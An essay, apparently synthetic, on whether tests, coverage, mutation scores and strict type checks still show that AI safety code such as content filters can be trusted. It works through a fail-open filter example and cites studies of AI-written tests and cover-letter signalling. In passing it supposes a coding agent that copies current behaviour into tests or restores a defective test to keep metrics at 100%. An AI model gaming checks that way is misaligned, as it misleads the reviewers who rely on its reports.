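# Do test counts and strict type checks still show that AI safety code can be trusted?

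## What tests, coverage, mutation scores and type checks measure

Safety tooling is software meant to detect, measure or block bad behaviour by an AI system. Examples include filters that hold back a chatbot's harmful replies, monitors that watch what an AI agent does on a company's computers, and tools that measure how often a model misbehaves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework for evaluating large language models, is an evaluation harness, which is a program that puts many questions to a model and collects the scores. Some of those scores come from a grader, often a second AI model that marks the first one's replies. The institute's *model graded* page lists toxicity, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as things to grade this way, since there is often no answer key for them.

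Faults in such tools are easy to miss. For example, a broken filter that lets everything through leaves the same empty log as a working filter that has had nothing to block.

Reading all of a tool's code to find out whether it works may take days, so reviewers tend to begin with the front page of its repository (the folder that holds the code and its history). There they find the number of tests, the share of the code that the tests run, a badge for a clean type check, and the documentation. All of this used to take people weeks of work, but a coding agent (an AI model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human direction) now produces it in minutes. How much a reviewer should still infer from it depends first on what each item measures.

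### Signs of care and direct evidence

A large number of tests supports two separate inferences. The first is that someone who took the trouble to write 300 tests probably took trouble over the rest of the program too. This depends on tests being tedious to write, and it weakens if they take no effort. The second is that the program gave these 300 results on these 300 inputs. This holds whoever or whatever wrote the tests, although it may not be very informative.

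Signalling theory, from economics, applies to the inference about the author. A signal is something visible that stands for a hidden quality, as a degree from a good university stands for ability to an employer. It works only if people who lack the quality find it hard to produce. *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) applied the theory to badges, the small images on a repository's front page that report things like "build passing" or "coverage 94%". The paper distinguished conventional signals, which are easy to produce and therefore easy to fake, from assessment signals, which are harder to produce for someone without the quality. A "pull requests welcome" badge is conventional, since anyone can paste it in. The paper classed coverage and build-status badges as assessment signals because an outside service determines what they show.

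Trockman and colleagues surveyed maintainers of JavaScript packages, and 88% of the 32 who answered agreed that badges in general indicate a project's quality. Some said that their badges showed code "built with love". Of the 57 outside contributors who answered, 53% agreed that badges indicate quality. Trockman and colleagues also examined 294,941 packages. They found no test code in 39.3% of them, whereas 93.5% of the packages with a quality-assurance badge had tests. Among packages with tests, those with such a badge had test suites about 18% larger, other things equal.

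In 2018 the badge was a fairly reliable sign that tests existed. It was weaker evidence that the tests were any good, because the study measured a test suite's quality by its size in bytes. Trockman and colleagues concede that size is "neither the only nor the most reliable indicator" of good testing. Official schemes use similar quantities. To earn the top badge in bestpractices.dev's *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (Gold Badge)*, an open-source project needs tests that run at least 90% of its statements and 80% of its branches.

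Direct evidence is easier to pin down with a program short enough to read in full.

### A filter in eight lines

The function below decides whether a chatbot may show a reply to its user. It lives in a file named `safety.py`.

```python
from judge import harm_score   # harm_score(reply: str) -> float

def is_safe(reply: str) -> bool:
    try:
        score = harm_score(reply)
    except Exception:
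        return True
    if score < 0.5:
        return True
    return False
```

`harm_score` sends the reply to a judge model, an AI model that rates text, and returns a harm score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very harmful). If the score is below 0.5, `is_safe` returns `True` and the user sees the reply. If the score is 0.5 or more, it returns `False`. If an error occurs in the `try` block, for example because the network is down or the code cannot read the judge's answer, Python jumps to the `except` line and `is_safe` returns `True`.

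Real filters have much the same structure. Mozilla.ai documents one under the title *openai moderation guardrail*. An OpenAI moderation model scores a text in several categories of harm, and the filter rejects the text if the model flags it or if the highest score exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

A type checker automatically checks, without running the program, that every value is of the kind its use requires. A strict check adds optional rules. Common types in Python include `str` (text), `float` (a number with a decimal point) and `bool` (either `True` or `False`). The command-line documentation for mypy, a widely used Python type checker, lists 13 optional rules that its strict mode switches on. One requires every function to declare the types of its inputs and result, and `is_safe` declares that it takes text and returns a `bool`. Another forbids calls to functions without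 such declarations, and `harm_score` has them. A third gives a warning when a function declared to return a particular type returns a value of unknown type. Here `score` is a `float`, which can be compared with 0.5, and all three `return` lines give a `bool`, so `is_safe` passes the strict check.

Passing the type check does rule out some mistakes. If the author had typed `"0.5"` in quotation marks, the program would compare a number with a piece of text and crash on the first reply that the judge scored. If the author had left out the last line, a harmful reply would produce `None` instead of `True` or `False`. The type check reports both mistakes before anyone runs the program. According to mypy's guide for existing projects, code that passes the strict mode basically never has a type-related error unless someone deliberately bypasses the check, for example with a comment that switches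 it off for a line.

But `True` and `False` are both `bool`, so code that returns `True` after a crash passes a type check just as code that returns `False` does. A threshold of 50.0 that should be 0.5 would also pass, because both values are `float`.

### Tests, oracles and mocks

A test runs some code and compares the result with an expected one. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into an input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which determines whether the output is correct. They regard the oracle as the difficult part. Their example is a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns "false". Accepting that answer requires a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year, and most real programs have no ready source of correct answers.

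Here are three tests for `is_safe`:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch
from safety import is_safe

def test_low_score() -> None:
    with patch("safety.harm_score", return_value=0.1):
        assert is_safe("any text") is True

def test_high_score() -> None:
    with patch("safety.harm_score", return_value=0.9):
        assert is_safe("any text") is False

def test_judge_crash() -> None:
    with patch("safety.harm_score", side_effect=RuntimeError):
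        assert is_safe("any text") is True
```

The three tests form the function's test suite, the set of automated tests that come with a program. In each test, the `assert` line contains the oracle, which is the answer the test's author has written down as correct, either `True` or `False`. A test fails if `is_safe` returns anything else, and all three pass.

The `patch` lines install a mock, a stand-in for a real component, programmed to return a chosen answer during a test. In `test_low_score` the mock returns 0.1 for any text, and in `test_judge_crash` it raises an error. Mocks are useful here because a real judge costs money, takes a second or two, may give the same text different scores, and can't be made to crash on demand. But no test calls the real judge, so these tests would still pass if it gave 0.1 to instructions for making a nerve agent.

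The number of tests alone is very little evidence that code can be trusted. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four language models write tests for 895 complicated Java functions, using four prompting methods. Of the 14,320 results, 1,073 were placeholders whose only assertion was that true is true. Such a test can compile, run and pass, and it raises the count by one. Shi and colleagues removed the placeholders before scoring, but the test count on a badge would include them.

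Oracles can also break in ways that are harder to spot. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system that AI wrote entirely, along with the compiler that built it. Twelve of the project's defects were in the oracles themselves. In one, the program that ran the compiler tests silently skipped a case because it had no expected result on file, so the coding agent that relied on those tests saw no failure.

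### What coverage counts

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that run when its tests run. `is_safe` has eight lines, counting the one that begins with `def`. The test with a score of 0.1 runs five of them. It enters the function, calls the judge, reaches the `if` and returns `True`. The test with a score of 0.9 adds the last line, which makes six. The crash test adds the `except` line and the `return` beneath it. All eight lines have now run, so line coverage is 100%.

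Branch coverage is a little stricter. A branch is a place where the program can go one of two ways, and full branch coverage means that the tests have gone both ways at every branch. *Branch coverage measurement*, a page in the documentation of coverage.py, the standard Python tool, gives the example of a function that sets `y` to 10 if `x` is true and then returns `y`. A single test with a true `x` runs every line, so line coverage is 100%, but the function would crash on a false `x` because `y` would have no value. Branch coverage shows that no test has tried a false `x`. In `is_safe`, the `if` leads to `return True` for a score of 0.1 and to `return False` for 0.9, so the three tests go both ways and branch coverage is also 100%.

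Coverage doesn't measure the oracle, the part of a test that checks the result. If each test were changed to call `is_safe` and ignore the answer, coverage would stay at 100%. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, 623 tests failed because the expected result contradicted the program under test. A coverage tool still counts all the code that such a test ran before it failed.

The coverage figure also depends on what the author leaves out. With coverage.py, a comment can exclude a line or a block from the measurement. If the author put that comment on the `except` line of `is_safe`, coverage.py would ignore the crash branch, and the first two tests would reach 100% without a third.

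Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because tests provide no evidence about code they never ran. In a February 2026 post on the ploeh blog about how to judge tests that nobody wrote by hand or ever saw fail, the programmer Mark Seemann treats coverage as a minimum bar in this sense. In his view, a language model whose tests cover only 30% of the code has done poor work, and high coverage is the least one can ask for.

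### Four mutants

Mutation testing comes closer than coverage to measuring the oracle, the part of a test that decides whether the program's output is correct. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate fault. The test suite kills the mutant if at least one test fails on it; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. Tests that run code without checking its output kill almost no mutants, so they barely raise the mutation score even though they raise coverage.

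Tools generate mutants by rule. For example, mutmut, a mutation tester for Python, changes `<` to `<=` and adds 1 to whole numbers. According to its documentation, the changes are meant to be "as subtle as possible". The table shows four mutants of `is_safe` made with similar changes, and what each one returns in the three tests.

| Change to `is_safe` | Score 0.1 (test expects `True`) | Score 0.9 (test expects `False`) | Crash (test expects `True`) | Outcome |
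|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<` becomes `<=` | `True` | `False` | `True` | survives |
| `<` becomes `>` | `False` | `True` | `True` | killed |
| `0.5` becomes `1.5` | `True` | `True` | `True` | killed |
| crash branch returns `False` | `True` | `False` | `False` | killed |

The tests catch three of the four mutants, for a mutation score of 75%. All four pass the strict type check. The remaining mutant behaves differently from the original only when the score is exactly 0.5, and no test tries that score. A fourth test closes this gap by having the mock return 0.5 and expecting `False`. The original passes, but the mutant returns `True` and fails, which raises the mutation score to 100%.

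Mutation testing worked as intended here, since it revealed an input that nobody had tried. But it doesn't show whether the `False` in the fourth test is correct. The filter in *openai moderation guardrail* rejects a text when the highest score exceeds 0.5, so it accepts a text at exactly 0.5 unless OpenAI's model has flagged it. `is_safe` blocks the same text. Either rule could be right. Someone who wants to kill the mutant and has no rule to consult will look at what the code does at 0.5 and copy the result into the test.

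A score of 100% also depends on which mutants are on the list. A fifth mutant could make `is_safe` send the judge an empty string in place of the reply. This would be disastrous in use, because the judge would never see what the chatbot wrote. All four tests would still pass, since the mock returns its programmed score for any text, so the mutation score would drop to 80%. If the mutant sent `None` instead, a type checker would reject it, because `harm_score` accepts only text. mutmut has an option to discard mutants that fail the type check, which saves time but, according to its documentation, can hide a few relevant mutants.

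Mutation tools tend to make few changes to error-handling code. PIT, the Java mutation tool that Shi and colleagues used for comparison, produced a mutant for only 45.3% of the `catch` blocks in their functions (`catch` is Java's version of Python's `except`) and for 1.4% of the statements that deliberately raise an error. When Shi and colleagues made their own mutants by emptying the `catch` blocks, the tests written by language models scored 0.100 out of 1, which means they missed about nine in ten of those changes. Developers can also exempt code from mutation in mutmut, whose documentation suggests doing so for error-handling branches that are hard to test in isolation, such as the crash branch of `is_safe`. The suite above is unusually thorough by this standard, because it reaches the crash branch and checks the output.

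Running time also limits mutation testing. As Seemann points out, a code base may contain thousands of comparison operators, and each mutant needs a run of the test suite. Measuring coverage takes one run in total. Mutants are also artificial faults, so killing many of them does not by itself show that a test suite finds many real bugs.

### The defect

Suppose the company's password for the judge model expires on a Friday evening. Every call to `harm_score` then crashes. `is_safe` catches the error and returns `True`, so every reply counts as safe, even those the judge would have scored at 0.99. Engineers call this failing open, which means that a tool lets everything through when it breaks. Users see no error message, and the function as written keeps no record of the crash.

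The code passes the strict type check and has full line and branch coverage and a mutation score of 100% on the four mutants in the table. One of its tests, `test_judge_crash`, passes only because of the defect.

The mutant in the last row of the table is the repaired program, because its crash branch returns `False` and so blocks a reply when the judge is unavailable. Mutation testing treats the current program as correct and every change to it as a fault, so a quarter of the suite's mutation score comes from rejecting the repair. Deleting the bad test would lower both line coverage and the mutation score to 75%, because two of the eight lines would no longer run and the repaired program would survive as a mutant. An agent told to raise both figures to 100% would therefore have a reason to restore the test.

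Whether `True` is wrong here depends on the specification, a statement of what the program should do that is made separately from the code. If the specification for `is_safe` is "show no reply that the judge has not scored", then the crash branch is a defect. A different specification could permit it. The operator of a recipe chatbot, for example, might prefer unfiltered replies to a chatbot that goes silent at every network fault. OpenAI ships something close to this as the default in its Guardrails library, which developers use to screen a model's inputs and outputs. If a check fails to run, for example because the settings name a model that does not exist, the library reports that the check found no violation and carries on. OpenAI documents this as "fail-safe mode", and developers who want an error instead have to switch on a second, stricter mode. The library's behaviour is therefore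 a documented choice, but there is no sign that anyone chose the behaviour of `is_safe`.

Mughal and Bilal count a docstring, the short description at the top of a function, as a possible specification, because it states the intended behaviour in a form that people can inspect. This works if someone wrote the docstring with the intended behaviour in mind. An agent that writes it by reading the finished function will produce something like "Returns True if the reply is safe or if the judge is unavailable". That describes the code accurately, but it presents a defect, treating unchecked replies as safe, as intended behaviour.

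A regression test records what the code does now so that later changes are noticed. This is useful, because if a colleague accidentally alters the threshold next month, `test_low_score` or `test_high_score` may catch it. But as Mughal and Bilal explain, an oracle that takes its answers from the code misses any bug that is already there. The practice is older than language models. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that EvoSuite and Randoop, two established automatic test generators, record the code's current behaviour and so treat that behaviour as correct. When the recorded behaviour is wrong, as it is in `test_judge_crash`, the test passes on the faulty code and adds to its coverage.

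Three hundred more tests of this kind would not reveal the bug. An agent could write one for every hundredth between 0 and 1, then add timeouts, expired passwords and garbled answers from the judge. If it kept copying the expected results from what the function returns, it would expect `True` after every crash, and the report would read "304 passed". A reviewer who starts from the requirement "show no reply that the judge has not scored" would find the bug on the first run of a single test, in which the judge crashes and the expected result is `False`.

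## The view that a polished repository no longer tells a reviewer anything

The software engineer Simon Willison (2026) argues in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* that a hundred commits (saved changes), a good readme file and automated tests no longer give a stranger decent grounds to think that a repository's author took care. With a coding agent, he can make such a repository in half an hour, with tests for every line of code, and it looks the same as one that somebody laboured over. It may even be as good, but Willison writes that he "can't tell from looking at it", even for his own projects.

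Willison, who has 25 years of experience, finds that agents get routine jobs right again and again. He has therefore stopped reading every line they write, even in software for real use, and he feels guilty about it. He used to separate his own practice sharply from vibe coding, which means accepting an AI's program without looking at the code, but he now finds the two converging. When he looks at somebody else's project, he most wants to know whether anyone has used it. He would trust a vibe-coded tool more if its author had run it every day for two weeks than if the agent had just written it, and he values that use above the quality of the tests and documentation.

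### Why a cheap sign carries little information

The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of signalling in 1973, using education as the example. If less able people find studying harder, some level of education can seem worth the effort to able people but not to others. A degree then separates the two groups, even if the course taught nothing useful.

The same reasoning applies to test suites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an author would spend up to 20 hours to gain a reputation for care. A careful author already knows what the program should do and can write a decent suite in 10 hours. A careless author would have to find that out first and would need 40. Only careful authors then write tests, so a reviewer who sees tests can correctly infer that the author was careful. If a coding agent cuts both times to half an hour, both kinds of author have a reason to include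 tests, and the presence of tests no longer distinguishes them. This happens because the careless author's time fell below 20 hours. If only the careful author's time had fallen, tests would be as informative as before.

Bayes' rule determines how much a reviewer should change their mind. The table covers 1,000 repositories, again with invented numbers. In both rows, 300 authors are careful and 700 are careless. A "polished" repository has the tests, the clean type check and the documentation.

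| | Polished, careful author | Polished, careless author | Chance that a polished repository has a careful author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before coding agents | 240 (80% of 300) | 35 (5% of 700) | 240 of 275, or 87% |
| With coding agents | 270 (90% of 300) | 490 (70% of 700) | 270 of 760, or 36% |

A reviewer who knows nothing about a repository puts the chance that its author was careful at 30%. Before coding agents, polish raised that estimate to 87%, because careful authors were 16 times as likely as careless ones to produce it. With agents, they are only about 1.3 times as likely, so polish raises the estimate only to 36%.

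The chance that a polished repository has a careful author falls further if agents also change who publishes. Someone who couldn't have written a safety filter before can now publish one in an afternoon. If enough such people publish to cut the share of careful authors from 30% to 15%, that chance falls to 18%.

A lack of polish is still informative in this example. With agents, 240 of the 1,000 repositories lack it, and only 30 of those come from careful authors, so seeing an unpolished repository lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance that its author is careful from 30% to about 13%. The claim that polish "no longer tells a reviewer anything" is therefore too strong even on these assumptions. A reviewer can still mark a project down for having no tests, but should give it little credit for having them.

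### Cover letters on a freelance site

Nobody seems to have measured this collapse directly for test suites, but economists have measured it for cover letters. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses internal records from Freelancer.com, where people bid for small one-off jobs with a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out during that period, in November 2022, and the site released its own AI writing tool in April 2023.

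Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how well each proposal fitted the job, using nine criteria such as whether the applicant had read the details of the post. The total ranged from 0 to 18, with fit to the specific job counting double, and a proposal got zero for fit if the applicant had pasted it almost unchanged from an earlier one. The records also showed how long each applicant took between opening the post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. Employers couldn't see this time.

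In the earlier period, a proposal one standard deviation better raised an applicant's chances as much as bidding $25.67 less. In the later period, from late March 2024, it raised them as much as bidding $14.85 less. Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.88 points, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among people hired before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 that link was gone.

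Two details make the study more relevant to repositories. Proposals' scores were more spread out in 2024 than before, so AI had not made all proposals look alike. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer predicted anything. The time an applicant spent still predicted a good result, roughly as well as before, but employers could no longer tell from the proposal how much care the applicant had taken.

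Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since real employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the writing tool on the same site more closely, using 5.8 million bids from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring more crudely, by the overlap in keywords between letter and job post. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and employer callbacks fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who still did the work themselves got less credit for it. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired for the same kind of job, perhaps because they knew the applicants well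 enough to notice the change.

Both papers study the same website and mostly small jobs, so they are not two independent confirmations. They do establish that the mechanism in Spence's theory operates in practice, and quickly, since Cui and colleagues saw the decline in the first month.

### Pull requests

In open-source software, the equivalent of an application is a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that a maintainer accepts or rejects. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, from October 2026, reports that 59% of the maintainers who answered said contributions had increased since generative AI became widespread. Maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated work, and put the share at 31% on large projects.

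In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, Hilary Carter, the foundation's head of research, describes submissions that look clean at first glance but lack coherence, proper testing or a sense of how the project fits together. This is the same problem Willison complains about, seen by the people who receive the code. Among maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors, 64% said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews longer.

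These are estimates by a small group. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the survey had 234 respondents. Some of them contribute to projects without maintaining any, so the maintainers' percentages are based on even fewer answers. Contributors described themselves more favorably. Six in ten said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to submitting it unchecked. Either group could be overstating how careful it is.

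Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted cases instead of asking for estimates. They searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests with a label or title such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. The monthly number grew from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Two repositories accounted for about 42% of the total, so much of the growth may reflect the habits of a few maintainers.

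Of these pull requests, 97.9% were closed without a merge, half of them within about six hours. Maintainers did 90% of the closing, and bots or the authors themselves did the rest. The maintainers evidently could tell that these changes were slop, but this is weaker evidence against Willison than it first appears, because the study could only find slop that someone had recognised. A polished but worthless change that fooled its reviewer would carry no label, and Raskin and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound for this kind of reason.

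The reasons maintainers gave for rejecting changes are more informative than the rejection rate. In 439 cases they gave no reason. In 117 they wrote only that the change looked AI-generated, and in 82 they pointed to the author's profile, such as a new account that had opened many pull requests in a short time. They cited missing evidence of testing in 67 cases and a failed build in 42. The figures are hard to interpret because so many rejections came without a reason, but maintainers seem to have relied heavily on guesses about the author, as we would expect if the usual signs of care no longer helped them.

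### Submissions in AI safety research

AI safety has seen the same surge. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers research into how neural networks work internally, received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Its program chairs, who specialize in the subject, reported that they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026.

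The chairs ran every paper and review through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. The best papers were still mostly in human prose. Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the text in over 90% of spotlight papers, and the flagged share rose steadily from spotlight papers to rejected ones. The chairs rejected 59 submissions before review because of incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references.

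Many of the reviews were AI-written too. Pangram flagged some of the text as AI-written in half of the 2026 reviews and all of it in 17%. Heavily AI-written papers got an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human ones. For the 24 of these papers that had a clear case of each kind of review, the AI-written reviews scored the same paper 1.38 points higher on average. If generated polish raises a language model's ratings more than a person's, a reviewer who hands the job to a model gains less than it seems. Zorz reports that three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey already use AI tools to help vet contributions.

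Pangram measures prose style, so it can't show whether an AI designed or ran the experiments. Human reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding AI-generated, in which case the scores partly measure prejudice. The sample is also small, at 24 papers.

LessWrong, a forum where researchers publish a good deal of work on AI alignment, has had a similar problem for longer. In *Raemon's Shortform*, the moderator Raemon counted 10 to 20 new users a day who posted what looked like AI-written accounts of discovering an "emergent" process while talking to a chatbot. Few reviewers would mistake those for research, but newcomers who bring an interpretability project they built with an AI are harder to judge. A moderator guessed that many of them are sincere and that their code may well run and do roughly what they say. But they judged their results by asking the altered model a few simple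 questions whose answers didn't mean much, so they had no sound way to tell whether the experiment had succeeded.

LessWrong responded with the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must put AI-written text in labelled blocks, though code is exempt, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its AI detector, now including posts by established users. One user objected that a label treats weeks of careful AI-assisted research the same as something that took a minute, which removes the reason to spend the weeks. The moderators replied that the rejected posts were bad enough to justify the rule. Both points fit Spence's theory. When reviewers can't tell which work was done carefully, careful authors suffer along with everyone else, but a reviewer with hundreds of submissions may still do best by using a crude filter.

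### Whether the program works

Willison's argument rules out judging the author by the tests, but it doesn't affect what the tests establish about the program. A cover letter is useful only for predicting who will be good at the job, so it becomes useless when it stops doing that. A test suite can still catch a later change to the threshold in `is_safe`, whoever wrote the tests. How much the tests establish depends on the quality of AI-written tests, which researchers have measured separately.

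A reviewer cares about the author's diligence mainly because it helps predict whether the program works. To extend the invented example, suppose that 90% of programs by careful authors work and 30% of those by careless authors do. Before agents, a polished repository had an 82% chance of working. With agents, the figure drops to 51% if nothing else changes. But agents now write the careless authors' code. If that raises those authors' success rate from 30% to 70%, a polished repository has a 77% chance of working, close to the original 82%, even though the reviewer can infer much less about the author's diligence.

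Much therefore depends on how well agents work without close supervision, and the evidence on this is more encouraging than complaints about AI slop suggest. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs freelancers completed after the writing tool arrived, though they call that result preliminary. Zorz reports that in 2025 Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, described the project as overwhelmed by worthless AI-written security reports. By April 2026, Stenberg said that these had stopped and that curl was receiving more and more really good reports, nearly all written with AI help.

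Safety tooling is a less favourable case than this average. Willison's example of a job that an agent can be trusted with is a web endpoint that runs a database query and returns the result. If it breaks, the page that needs the data comes up empty and somebody complains. When the judge model behind `is_safe` goes down, the chatbot keeps running as usual, so people don't notice the fault. An agent's good record on code whose faults get noticed is therefore weak evidence that its safety code works.

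### Use and reputation as substitutes

Willison prefers evidence that somebody has used the program. This evidence is useful because an agent that can write 300 tests in minutes still can't fit two weeks of daily use into half an hour. It can write a readme that claims two weeks of use, though, so the reviewer needs to hear from the users. Use is also partly direct evidence, since it exposes the program to inputs that its author didn't choose. Willison sets a higher bar for large companies. He wouldn't want a customer database unless at least two other giant firms had run it successfully for six months.

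A new safety tool has no users, and a reviewer often decides whether it gets its first ones. If every reviewer waited until someone else had used a tool for six months, no new tool would be adopted.

Even people who use a tool may learn little about its worst faults. Suppose the judge behind `is_safe` fails on one day a year. Two weeks of daily use have about a 4% chance of including that day, and even if they do, the users notice nothing and report that the filter works. Users complain when a filter blocks something harmless, because they can see that happen, but they seldom learn of a harmful reply that went to somebody else. A developer who follows their feedback will therefore tend to loosen the filter.

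Willison says that when he uses another team's code in a large company, he reads the documentation, tries the software, and looks at the code only if problems appear. That is sensible for his example, a service that resizes images, because a badly resized image looks wrong. He also sees a danger in treating agents this way, because each time an agent gets something right without supervision, he becomes a little more likely to trust it when he shouldn't.

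Reputation is the other substitute. Willison trusts a human team partly because bad work would hurt its professional reputation, and he points out that a coding agent has none to lose. The people who publish the agent's work do have reputations to lose, and reviewers are already relying on that. Zorz writes that most maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey who lack formal rules either trust contributors they know or read the code, while about a quarter have no check at all. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's reputation score and callbacks rose by 22% after the writing tool appeared. They warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

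Relying on reputation may also not work very well. In Galdin and Silbert's estimates, what employers could see about a worker apart from the proposal, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. A research group's years of published tools are better evidence than a freelancer's star rating, so the figure probably understates how useful reputation is for judging safety software. But a good reputation doesn't show how a particular function behaves when its judge model is unavailable. OpenAI has a great deal of reputation at stake, yet its Guardrails library lets text through by default when a check fails to run. A reviewer would have to learn that from the documentation or a test.

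## The view that AI-written tests are as good as human ones

Supporters of this view say that tests written by recent AI models catch faults about as often as human-written ones. If they are right, a reviewer who no longer takes tests as a sign of care can still rely on them to catch faults.

AI-written tests can find bugs that people have missed. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that reads a Python package, infers general properties the code should have, and checks them on many generated inputs. A typical property would be that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and pandas, all among the most widely used Python packages, and developers have fixed several. The pandas project's own tests, which number more than 20,000, had not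 caught the bugs in that package.

The makers of Hypothesis, a Python testing library, say the model in that search was Claude Opus 4.1. In one false alarm they describe, the model tested a function that returns the date of Easter and reported a bug because the date was not a Sunday. The model's oracle was wrong, because the function can work out Easter in a different calendar and then convert the date to the modern one, so the result need not be a Sunday.

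### Claude's tests against those of Django and pandas

Bug hunts like this one are special projects in which people check the reports by hand. A reviewer more often faces tests that an agent wrote while building something else. In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, Leith (2026) compared such tests with human ones.

The AI-written tests come from Extractor, a tool that recovers data formats from compiled Apple software. Leith, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, directed the project, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all of the code over several weeks, including 1,423 tests. In 78% of the episodes where Claude wrote or edited tests, nobody had asked for any. The code was never public, so Claude could not have seen its tests in training. The human tests come from pandas and from Django, a framework for building websites. Both projects have had experienced maintainers and many users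 for over a decade.

Leith judged the tests mainly by breaking the code and checking whether they failed. In one method, Leith undid real bug fixes. For each sampled test, Leith went back to the commit that added the test and confirmed that it passed. Leith then restored the program files to their state before that commit, kept the test, and ran it again. A good test should fail at this point because the old bug is back.

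Two more methods use mutants. In the per-commit method, a tool alters only lines that the test's own commit changed. In the coverage-based method, it alters any line that the test runs, which reaches more of the program but includes code that has little to do with the test's purpose. Leith also measured mutation scores for whole test suites, using only Django's `utils` package because it is about as large as Extractor.

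| | Extractor (AI-written) | Django (human-written) | pandas (human-written) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when the original fix is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutants killed, per-commit | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutants killed, coverage-based | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Mutants killed by the whole suite | 58.8% | 58.3% (`utils` only) | not measured |
| Tests with a critical design flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
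| Tests with a moderate design flaw | 19.4% | 12.9% | 14.8% |

Similar percentages can come about by chance, and an ordinary significance test can miss a real difference when the sample is small. Leith therefore calculated non-inferiority bounds, which give the largest shortfall consistent with the data at 95% confidence. When Leith undid the original fixes, Extractor's rate was 1.1 percentage points below Django's, and the true gap is unlikely to exceed 3.3 points. Against pandas, the limit is 1.4 points. In the per-commit version, Extractor is at most 0.5 points worse than Django and at least 2.4 points better than pandas. The coverage-based version gives the loosest of these bounds, 5.9 points against Django.

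Leith doesn't specify how large a shortfall would be too large, so readers have to decide whether 5.9 points matters. The per-commit bounds may also be too tight, because tests from the same commit probably share strengths and weaknesses. Extractor's 234 tests in that experiment came from only 48 commits, whereas every Django and pandas test came from a different commit.

The rates of over 95% are less impressive than they look. If a commit added a new function, undoing the commit leaves the test with nothing to call, so the test fails whatever it checks, and Leith counts that failure as a success. Three of the seven Extractor tests with the weakest assertions succeeded this way. Leith lists no such case among the weak tests from Django and pandas, so the rule may have slightly favoured Extractor.

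The last two rows of the table come from a seven-part rubric. AI agents read each test and judged, for example, whether it checks what it is described as checking, how strict its assertions are, and whether its set-up creates the situation it is meant to test. A flaw was rated critical only if an agent demonstrated it by running code and at least two of three other agents reproduced it. A person then verified every critical flaw.

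One of these flaws was in a test for a function that looks up a program file by name. The function tries an exact match first and accepts a partial match only as a last resort. According to its description, the test proves that the exact match takes priority. But its set-up contained only one file, which both kinds of match would find, so the test still passed when the exact-match code was deleted. Adding a second file with a similar name would fix the test.

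The rubric results support this view the least. The three projects had only 12 critical flaws between them, too few to rank the projects, but 58 of Extractor's 298 tests had moderate flaws, a clearly higher share than in Django. Leith gives non-inferiority bounds only for the critical flaws.

### Other projects and older models

Extractor was Leith's own project, so results from other projects are important. Leith found two large open-source projects with enough tests written by recent Claude models. Quay, which stores packaged software for distribution, had 214 such tests, and AWX, which automates IT administration, had 102. In the coverage-based version, Quay's tests killed 44.8% of mutants and AWX's killed 58.8%, compared with 50.0% for Django's. Critical flaws were slightly more common than in Extractor, at 3.7% for Quay and 2.9% for AWX. The samples are small, and the data are consistent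 with Quay's kill rate being as much as 7.8 points below Django's. A Quay maintainer told Leith that Claude had worked largely autonomously, with instructions to write both unit and integration tests. Nobody from AWX replied, so it is unclear whether people rewrote some of its tests.

Leith had first looked for more projects written entirely by AI, but the great majority of those advertised that way were a few hundred lines long and had no real test suite. The favourable results therefore come from one researcher's carefully run project and two established ones. They provide little evidence about a filter that a newcomer builds in an afternoon, the kind of repository that worries Willison.

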